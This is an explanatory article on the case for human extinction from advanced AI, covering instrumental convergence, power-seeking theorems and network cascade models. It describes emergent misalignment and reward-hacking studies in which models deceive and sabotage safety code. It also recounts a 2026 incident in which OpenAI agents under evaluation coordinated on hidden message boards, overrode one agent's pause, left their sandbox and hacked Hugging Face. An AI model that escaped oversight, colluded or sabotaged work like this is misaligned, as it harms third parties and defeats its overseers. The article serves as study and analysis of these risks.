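# Could advanced AI cause human extinction? The arguments over how far a system's influence can reach

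## What the extinction claim says, and where it depends on reach

Human extinction from artificial intelligence is the hypothesis that an AI system, or people using one, could cause the death of every human. Those who take it seriously mostly have a future system in mind, often a superintelligence, which is a hypothetical system that outperforms humans at almost every mental task. Such a system would run on computers in particular places, while about eight billion people live across every continent, some with little connection to any network. An argument for the hypothesis has to explain how the system's effects would reach all of them, and much of the dispute between its supporters and critics is about whether anyone has done so.

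### Extinction, collapse, takeover and disempowerment

In public debate, one word often covers several outcomes. Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society to others. Academic usage is also inconsistent. The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed keeping "existential risk" mainly for extinction. In the wider sense common in philosophy, an existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. This sense is more useful for telling outcomes apart.

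Extinction is the death of every human being. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that even a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct. Even an unprecedented collapse is not extinction if anyone survives, and a disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive. A takeover is an AI system, or a group of them, gaining control that humans cannot take back. Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human say over the future. People may survive it, possibly in material comfort, and it need not begin with a disaster, since institutions could hand over one decision after another until nobody can realistically reclaim them.

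Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for another. If an AI disabled the power grids of several countries, that would show it could cause severe disruption, but it would be very weak evidence on whether scattered populations could adapt. Paul Christiano distinguishes two of the claims. He once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making systems pursue what their developers intend) and joined the company's board in September 2026. According to Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and adds: "If that happens then most people could die." He is less confident about the deaths than about the loss of control, and the death of most people would still not be extinction.

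One outcome can still lead to another. The physicist and writer Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that a catastrophe that killed "only" hundreds of millions might set off war, infrastructure breakdown or ecological collapse, and that these might kill the survivors. This further causal claim needs its own support.

### Reach, control and scope of aims

Skill alone doesn't determine how much of the world a system can affect or how broad its goals are, as chess engines show. The best engines beat every human player, but an engine's reach, meaning how much of the world its actions can change, is limited to a board of 64 squares. Its control is the part of that reach it can foresee and steer well enough to achieve its aims, and on the board its control is superb. Its scope of aims, meaning how much of the world and of the future its goals cover, is limited to the result of the current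 game. The engine has no model of the computer it runs on, of its opponent as a person, or of tomorrow. A faster processor improves its chess but doesn't extend its reach, its scope of aims, or what it models beyond the game.

A system can have one of these three properties without the others. A program that picks videos for hundreds of millions of viewers has a long reach, but it has very little control over what the viewers do next, and its aims may extend no further than the next click. Another system could have goals about the whole planet but be able to affect it only through a chat window. Deliberate extinction would require all three properties: effects that reach every human being, enough control to keep those effects on course, and aims for which human survival is an obstacle or irrelevant. An accident might require only reach, but then nothing would steer the effects towards the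 people they had missed.

Writers disagree about how far the chess example applies to present systems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) classed the language models of the time as narrow systems, whose failures stay within particular domains even when the consequences are dire. Nielsen, by contrast, treats a superhuman Go program as an early hint of what systems might do across many domains. The Brookings commentary is right about game-playing programs, but its view is less well supported for agents, AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal using tools such as software, accounts or machines. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

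Official documents often use the phrase "loss of control" to mean that people lose control of an AI. This can happen even when the AI has very little control over the world, much as a driver can lose control of a car that nothing else is steering.

### The argument as a chain

For an AI acting on its own, the case for extinction has six links, and each assumes something different about reach.

1. A system has aims that conflict with human survival. What matters here is scope of aims. The goals need not mention people, so long as they extend far enough for people to be in the way, or for the things people live on to be useful. Swoboda and colleagues trace the usual reasoning. Designers find it hard to specify what they really want, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. And many different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued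 operation, a claim known as instrumental convergence. A goal confined to one chessboard, in a system that models nothing else, gives no such reason. The link therefore assumes a system whose picture of the world already extends well past its task.

2. It acts outside its assigned setting. This assumes a way out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, list three features of a deployment that matter: how critical the connected systems are, what access the AI has (to the internet, to cloud computing, to users it talks with), and what it has permission to do, such as run code or open accounts. An AI with access to cloud computing has openings that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

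3. Its effects spread. Here the assumption is that distant places are connected and vulnerable in similar ways. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that if essential institutions share models or infrastructure, their failures may be correlated instead of isolated. When each affected system goes on to affect others, the result is a cascade. A cascade extends reach without necessarily extending control, because it can run on into places where the system that started it can predict nothing.

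4. It gains physical means. Altered data harms nobody's body until something turns it into a physical event. The link assumes that reach passes from computers through people, money and machines into factories, power supplies or weapons.

5. Resistance fails. Reach becomes relative at this point: the system has to outdo everyone who is trying to stop it. In the version that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, a superintelligence could anticipate and counter any human attempt to regain control, which lets intelligence stand in for reach. Sienicki and Sienicki express the contest as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where the first term is what AI systems can consequentially do at a given time and the second is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale. Nor does a widening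 gap prove that safeguards have failed, since the margin may still be ample.

6. Nobody survives. Only this link requires complete reach. The earlier ones can succeed for the most part, with most computers, most governments or most of the population affected. This one fails if a single viable community anywhere escapes and endures. People live far apart and in very different conditions, and some would adapt, so the argument must show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

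Sienicki and Sienicki, whose own sequence is similar, stress that evidence for one step is not automatically evidence for the whole pathway. They also warn against reading such a sequence too rigidly, because steps may happen together and some paths begin partway along. Blocking one step reduces the risk only from the paths that run through it.

### Two routes, and who is acting

From the fourth link onward the path can divide. A system might kill everyone directly, using one or more lethal means while governments and armies still exist. Nearly all the difficulty then falls on the last link, because the effects have to find people who are hiding from them and to go on finding them after society has broken down. (This is the route that Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, counting only a complete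 wipeout as success.)

Alternatively, the system might gain control first. Extinction would come later, as a by-product of the system's use of land and energy, or because it removed people as a remaining threat. A system that nobody can dislodge would not need to reach everyone quickly. But this route requires far more control, because someone or something must keep the power stations and chip factories running. It also needs the extra premise that a system in charge would end human life, or let it end, when it could leave people alive and powerless. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides the extinction view the same way, into a claim that humans will lose control of superintelligence and a second claim that an uncontrolled superintelligence is incompatible with human life. In some versions, a system that had seemed cooperative takes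 over suddenly. In others, people cede control gradually as AI replaces them across economic, political and social functions.

Extinction scenarios also differ in who supplies the AI's aim. The AI may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers or users did not intend, or it may do exactly what a person asks. Nielsen thinks the second possibility is the more basic danger and that debate about rogue machines has obscured it. He argues that the danger comes from the power superintelligence would confer, because it might uncover what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily deployed technology that could end humanity. He adds that nobody yet knows of one.

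People can also extend an AI system's reach, because they have hands, premises, bank accounts and legal standing and can easily act outside a computer. Few have a motive to cause extinction, since most people who want power also want to live and to have others to exercise it over. Nielsen gives as an exception Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, whose leaders moved from predicting an apocalypse to trying to cause one. Their attacks killed dozens of people but fell far short of that aim, and he worries that AI would supply the competence such groups have lacked. The reply he rates highest is that institutions would police materials and equipment, as they have for earlier technologies, with AI to help them. He accepts this for the short term but doubts that institutions could keep up if capabilities advanced abruptly.

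### How the argument developed

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines, which would design better ones still, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. His claim was about ability and left open how such a machine would act on the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, addressed that question in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He argued that an AI indifferent to people could destroy them because it had other uses for the matter they are made of, and he sketched how a system with no body might acquire physical tools through the internet. Also in 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.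 The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014), with the example of a machine told to make paper clips that takes over the resources people need and then resists being stopped.

The extinction claim entered mainstream politics on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced a one-sentence statement (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. (Vermeer's article misdates it to 2024.) The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) counted more than 350 signatories. The statement is good evidence that many experts were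 worried, but it gives no mechanism or probability, so it can't be used to assess any step in the argument for extinction.

### Who holds what in 2026

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps, which differ largely over how far AI's power extends. The dominance camp thinks the first country or company to build superintelligence can overpower every rival and will keep control of its system. The extinction camp expects AI to be equally powerful but thinks its builders will lose control of it. The replacement camp expects AI to take over much human work without enabling anyone, human or machine, to overpower the rest of the world. They acknowledge that the camps overlap and that many experts hedge.

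The broadest official account is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts helped to produce it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts consider this "implausible", while others think it could lead to outcomes as severe as human extinction. Doubters argue that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives the opportunity, all at once. Based on evidence from before December 2025, the report judged that current systems lacked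 the capabilities. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves to new machines.

The Hugging Face break-in came after that cut-off. On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. Its brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, describes agents pursuing a goal their developers had not assigned, cheating on an evaluation, and leaving their restricted environment to do it. dpa-AFX's *UN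 Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that around 1,200 agents were involved. This is direct evidence for the second link, action outside the assigned setting, and some evidence for the third. For the first, it shows a conflict with the developers' intentions, which is far from a conflict with human survival. The panel also defines loss of control more loosely than the February report does. Its definition requires that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, but not that the situation be hard to reverse. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it take the uncertainty as a sign that systems will stay controllable.

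Individual researchers take stronger positions on both sides. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio called the threat unprecedented and accused AI companies of offering no convincing technical solutions. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a broader outcome than extinction. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton's own figure is 10% to 20%, but he calls all such numbers wild guesses. AI researchers have also described extinction as a plausible outcome in surveys.

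Sceptics object to different parts of the argument. Some doubt the claim about aims, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who told an interviewer in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Those who trust monitoring expect resistance to succeed. Vermeer asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and his doubts were about whether it could kill the survivors.

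## Why a system built for one task might act beyond it

The first premise in the case for extinction is that an AI system's aims would conflict with human survival. Developers give AI systems tasks such as writing software or answering questions, none of which is about gaining power over people. The usual explanation of how such tasks could lead to a conflict is instrumental convergence, a claim developed by Omohundro and Bostrom that systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same means, such as power.

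### From a goal to the means

Bostrom starts from his orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Suppose we know only that a system has a goal and chooses whatever actions serve it best.

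Some conditions help a system achieve almost any goal. It needs to keep running, because it achieves nothing once somebody switches it off. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's version of this point, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The system also has a reason to keep its present goal, because it will stop working towards it if somebody rewrites its goal. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources widen what it can do. Bostrom infers that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue these things. People then become an obstacle, because they can switch the system off or change its goal, and because they use resources that it could use.

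A system might act beyond its task even if its final goal doesn't sound ambitious. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites an example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in which a machine tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware. The goal is only to find a proof, but it doesn't limit how much of the world the machine may use to do so.

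### What Turner and colleagues proved

In a paper published in 2021, Turner and colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). It has a finite set of states, actions that move the system between states, and a reward function R that assigns each state a number and represents the goal. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the total discounted reward.

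In this model, a state gives a system power if the system could do well from there under many different reward functions. The formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V*(s, γ) is the best total obtainable from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the system already occupies, over which it has no control, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

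A small decision tree shows the effect. A system faces two buttons. *Off* leads to a single state, O, where the system stays for ever. *On* leads through a corridor, J, to a choice of three rooms, A, B and C, and the system stays for ever in the room it picks. Every state gets a random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A very patient system, with γ close to 1, chooses only by the reward of the state it ends up in, so it presses *on* unless O has the highest reward of the four final states. O has the highest reward in a quarter of draws, so the system presses *on* for three quarters of random goals. With 99 rooms, it would do so for 99%. The corridor has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws, and O has a POWER of 1/2.

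The theorem doesn't depend on uniform draws. If a reward function gives O, A, B and C the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, those values can be shuffled among the four states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest value in one of the rooms and so favour *on*. Turner and colleagues prove the general version for systems that maximise their average reward over the long run. If two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other with the states relabelled, then at least as many shuffled versions of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so most shuffled versions favour avoiding it. Similarly, in Pac-Man, most reward functions favour steering away from a nearby ghost, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

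The proof covers optimal behaviour in finite environments that the system can fully observe. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. Seeking power is also not always the best choice. In one of their examples, one action leads to more POWER than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best choice for only a third of random goals. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal systems tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

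### What the theorem leaves open

Pressing *on* is a long way from disempowering humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
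- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow says a billion dollars would help him too, but he doesn't try to get it because trying would take more time than the money is worth to him and would probably fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges even Goal Realization, arguing that the existing accounts of what it is to "promote" a goal don't support a dangerous form of convergence.

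Turner and colleagues' theorem is closest to Goal Pursuit, but it concerns keeping options open rather than ruling anyone. Thorstad also doubts that counting reward functions is a good guide to behaviour. Suppose a developer replaces O in the tree with nine connected states that the system can move among but never leave, and in which it only counts sheep. By the same arithmetic as before, one of these nine states is now the best outcome for three quarters of random goals. If this result is believable, developers have an easy way to prevent shutdown avoidance. But a sophisticated system might regard all nine states as much the same, in which case the number of states on each side was never good evidence about what the system would do.

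His other example shuffles a man's values. The man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers makes him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more swaps that favour a crime. None of this makes him more likely to have become a criminal, because his values didn't come from a shuffle. An AI's values don't either, since people choose its training data and rewards, however imperfectly. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this gap "designer neutrality", and adds that such models describe systems clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so.

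Gallow grants Bostrom's assumption that desires are drawn at random, but reaches much weaker conclusions. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires give an independent random value to every way the world could turn out. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. In the tree, *on* is favoured because it covers three plans and the alternative covers one. When Sia has more plans to choose from, Gallow finds three tendencies. First, she tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, since an act with one certain outcome is more likely to be her favourite, or her least favourite, than an act whose value is averaged over many possible outcomes. Second, she tends to make choices that give her more choices later. If ten prizes are offered one a day and she can take only one, she takes the first only if she prefers it to the other nine, which is a one-in-ten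 chance. Third, in many decisions she tends to keep her present desires.

Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. A preference for further choices can even work against survival. If Sia can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, with another choice after each round she survives, she may well be more likely to play. Gallow also warns against treating "more likely" as "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. He concludes that the three tendencies give at most weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

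Goal preservation holds up better under Gallow's analysis than anything else on Bostrom's list, and it matters because a system that protects its goals has a reason to resist correction. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A commenter in the paper's LessWrong discussion replied that AI systems may judge every future state by the values they hold now, and so try to preserve those values anyway. The commenter added that humans are roughly like this and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. This reply shifts the question from what rationality requires to what developers are likely to build, and evidence can help answer that.

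### How proponents reply

Turner and colleagues anticipated the objection that nobody draws goals at random. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that creates no incentive for harmful power-seeking. In an online discussion of the theorems, Elstner accepts that Turner's work describes a collection of possible agents, and points to later work by Victoria Krakovna that extends them towards particular trained agents.

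*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that systems may seek power without assuming a random draw. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, and acquiring power often earns reward because it is useful. Developers can penalise the power-seeking they notice, but this may teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely. The paper cites an experiment in which language models trained to maximise their score in a game took the most power-seeking actions. This argument is more persuasive than the counting argument because it gives a cause that operates in real training, but it doesn't establish how much power a system would seek.

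*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends what it calls a kernel of truth in instrumental convergence. It argues that convergence predicts behaviour better when agents have an opportunity to gain absolute or near-absolute power. A little extra power may not be worth the effort and risk, whereas complete power would let an agent with almost any goal secure that goal against all interference. If this is right, the first step in the case for extinction, that a system would seek power, depends partly on the later steps about how far its influence could reach, because a system that sees no way to gain dominance has less reason to try.

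Thorstad replies that capable systems would understand why they shouldn't act beyond their task. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours so that it can run its trials. When Thorstad put this scenario to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he calls far from the best, it refused on the ground that its purpose would be to save lives. The refusal is evidence against the idea that a machine would take every instruction with disastrous literalness. It is much weaker evidence about how a system would act midway through a long task, when nobody has asked it a moral question.

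### Short horizons and local goals

The tree also shows how far the argument depends on patience. For any discount rate, *on* beats *off* when

(1 − γ) × R(J) + γ × (the best of R(A), R(B) and R(C)) > R(O)

With uniform random rewards, the share of goals that favour *on* is ½ + γ/4. That is 75% for a perfectly patient system (γ = 1) and 62.5% at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0, only the reward in the next state, the corridor or O, affects the system's choice. The three rooms then make no difference, so the share falls to 50% and the tendency to keep options open disappears.

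A similar calculation applies to seizing power. Suppose a system earns one unit of reward per step by doing its job. It could instead spend T steps earning nothing while it tries to gain control, with a probability p of success, after which it would earn k units per step. If it fails, it earns nothing more. The attempt pays only if

p × k × γ^T > 1

A modest change in how much a system discounts future rewards can determine whether trying to gain control is worthwhile. Suppose the attempt takes 100 steps and has an even chance of success. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, control would have to make the system more than 75,000 times as productive to justify the attempt. With a γ of 0.999, it would have to make the system only a little over twice as productive.

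A local goal instead limits k. If a chess program's only goal is to maximize its share of wins and it already wins 99% of its games, no amount of power can improve its results by more than about 1%. Even at γ = 0.999 and with success guaranteed, a hundred idle steps would reduce the value of its results by more than that. Gallow gives the example of a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or develop new technology would delay the delivery.

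Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made the general objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), arguing that many goals give a system little reason to take over the world. Even if a system were superhuman at its work and its goals differed somewhat from what people want, controlling the world might not be worth the trouble. The objection requires only that the system's goals be modest in extent or end soon, so it can apply even to a system that is neither moral nor well designed.

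Proponents reply that the market doesn't reward modest goals. A customer will pay more for an agent that can run a project for months than for one that answers a single question, so developers have a commercial reason to lengthen tasks and leave the details open. One premise of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for existential risk is that there will be strong incentives to build powerful agentic systems. The reply is convincing about the length of tasks, but much less so about the scope of a system's aims. A year-long project has a budget and an end date, and a system could plan skilfully across the whole year without having any goal for what happens afterwards. For its goal to cover everyone's future, something in training would have to extend that goal well past the task.

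A system built for one task might act beyond it because developers can't simply set how far ahead its goals extend. The discount rate, which determines how much later rewards count, is part of the training procedure. Thorstad (2024) distinguishes what training rewards from what a system learns to pursue, and the two can differ in time horizon as well as in content. A trained system could therefore be more or less short-sighted than its developers wanted.

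A short time horizon does not keep a system inside its assigned setting either. It rules out slow projects but can favour a fast method with very wide effects. In Russell's cancer example, the machine infects everyone because it has to finish quickly. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also had only a bounded task, an evaluation. Limited aims weaken the argument that a system would patiently seek control much more than the argument that it would take reckless shortcuts.

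### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Training a language model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming exercises in which the model's answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it to the user. The researchers then selected eight open questions unrelated to programming, and the model gave misaligned answers to them about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans and harmful advice to people who had asked for help. The original GPT-4o gave almost none.

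When the user in the exercises explained that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, training on it had hardly any such effect, so the flawed code alone can't account for the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from the apparent bad faith of giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user. The team found a weaker effect in some openly available models, and also trained a model that gave misaligned answers only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. In January 2026 *Nature* published a longer account of the work, which reported misaligned responses in up to half of cases for some models.

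In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a related result, involving behaviour as well as talk, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive and to cooperate with malicious users. In one test, it sabotaged code for safety research in about 12% of attempts. Changing the training instructions to permit cheating prevented most of the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

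These results are evidence against assuming that training on a narrow task has only narrow effects on behaviour. They also weaken Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding, because Betley's team altered GPT-4o, the same model that had given him a sensible answer about cancer. After such training, a model can presumably still recognise the moral reasons but stop acting on them. However, most of the altered models' answers remained ordinary, and the 20% figure comes from questions chosen partly because they brought out the effect. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse the effect.

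These behaviors are also poor evidence that a model seeks long-term power. A model that writes that AI should rule may be playing a villain, a common role in its training text, without any plan that lasts beyond the reply. Sabotaging code is closer to pursuing a goal, but the model did so only within the test it was given. Neither Betley's team nor Anthropic's measured how much immediate reward a model would give up for later power, and the inequality for seizing control depends on that amount.

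## How far effects spread through computer networks

The third link in the case for extinction requires effects to spread from system to system across much of the world, so a single escape from a test is not enough. Epidemiologists use a simple model of how infections spread, and it also works for computers.

### A simple model of a cascade

Suppose each affected system affects R others on average. One failure then leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and the expected total is

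1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

as long as R is below 1. An outbreak with R = 0.5 reaches 2 systems in total, counting the one where it began. With R = 0.9 it reaches 10, and with R = 0.99 it reaches 100. At 1 or above the sum has no limit, so the outbreak can continue until it runs out of vulnerable systems.

R depends on how many others each system connects to, what share of them are vulnerable, and how likely the failure is to cross before somebody intervenes. If every machine connects to 20 others, a tenth of them are vulnerable and the failure crosses half the time, R is 20 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1. Patching half of the vulnerable machines lowers R to 0.5, and the expected outbreak shrinks to 2 machines. Isolating machines also lowers R by reducing the number of connections. Using a mix of software lowers it too, because a flaw in one product doesn't affect the others. A shared supplier raises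 R because it links thousands of customers that have no direct connection to one another.

Even well above 1, an outbreak usually misses some systems. If a large number of machines connect at random and all of them are vulnerable, the share z that a major outbreak eventually reaches satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

which gives about 80% at R = 2 and 94% at R = 3. With eight billion machines, R would have to be about 23 before the expected number of escapes fell below one. A machine with no connections escapes at any value of R. Cascades are therefore a plausible way to disrupt most of the world and a poor way to reach all of it.

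AI agents could change this, because R need not stay fixed. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, carries a set of methods and stops where they fail. An agent can try other methods and look for systems it has missed. Sienicki and Sienicki list rapid communication, the use of external tools and long sequences of action among the properties that could together give a local error much wider consequences. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related approach, which derives indicators of AI risk from ecological population models.

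### Three cascades without advanced AI

On 6 May 2010, automated trading turned one large sale into a brief collapse of US share prices, known as the flash crash. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, without regard to price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, prices fell, and in response many traders' systems sold or withdrew from the market. The Dow Jones index dropped by almost 1,000 points, about 9%. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Most prices were back near their earlier levels within about 20 minutes. The crash had no direct physical consequences.

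The NotPetya worm, released in June 2017, did much more lasting damage. The US and British governments attribute it to Russia's military. It entered companies through an update to tax software that was common in Ukraine, then spread by itself through their internal networks. It brought down the network of one large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to Andy Greenberg's reporting in *Wired*. Multinational companies' networks carried it to more than 60 countries, and a White House estimate put the damage at $10 billion. Ships queued at terminals that the Danish company Maersk could no longer run properly, the drug maker Merck lost production, and staff at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand. Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, partly because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana and so preserved the only intact copy of a vital directory.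 Nobody switched NotPetya off, but its spread was limited because it had little ability to cross the open internet.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world's total by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some US emergency call centres lost service. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the machines that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them one at a time. Six days later, 97% of the company's Windows sensors were running again.

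In the CrowdStrike outage, all 8.5 million failures came from one supplier in a single step. The affected computers did not infect one another, so R from customer to customer was zero. An average such as R can therefore be a poor guide to risk when a few systems connect to millions of others.

All three events ended in recovery, and the longest physical disruptions lasted days or weeks. This is good evidence that societies can repair large failures in their networks. It is weaker evidence that they could do so against an intelligent opponent, because nothing in these cascades looked for new ways to break the networks while engineers, such as those at Maersk, repaired them.

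### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented AI case began two months before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note one agent left for others during training to 12 May, and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool flagged suspicious behaviour on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the message board the agents had improvised, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know how important the board was, and the agents had another message board by 8 July.

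METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the next five days. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and two of its researchers carried out the investigation with one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent should have worked alone. One of them asked for help on the new board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

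This growth looks like a cascade with R well above 1, but the comparison is loose. Agents came across the board over time, and their number rose partly because OpenAI launched new batches. The board worked more like CrowdStrike's update system than like a worm, since it was one shared place connecting agents that otherwise had no contact. It also let goals spread. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognising that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

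The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reported. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets.

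Many other organisations download models and software from Hugging Face, so a hidden change made to those files during the break-in could have spread much as NotPetya did through the tax software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company's published software was clean and that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The agents gained extensive access to a few organisations, but the damage did not spread to those organisations' users.

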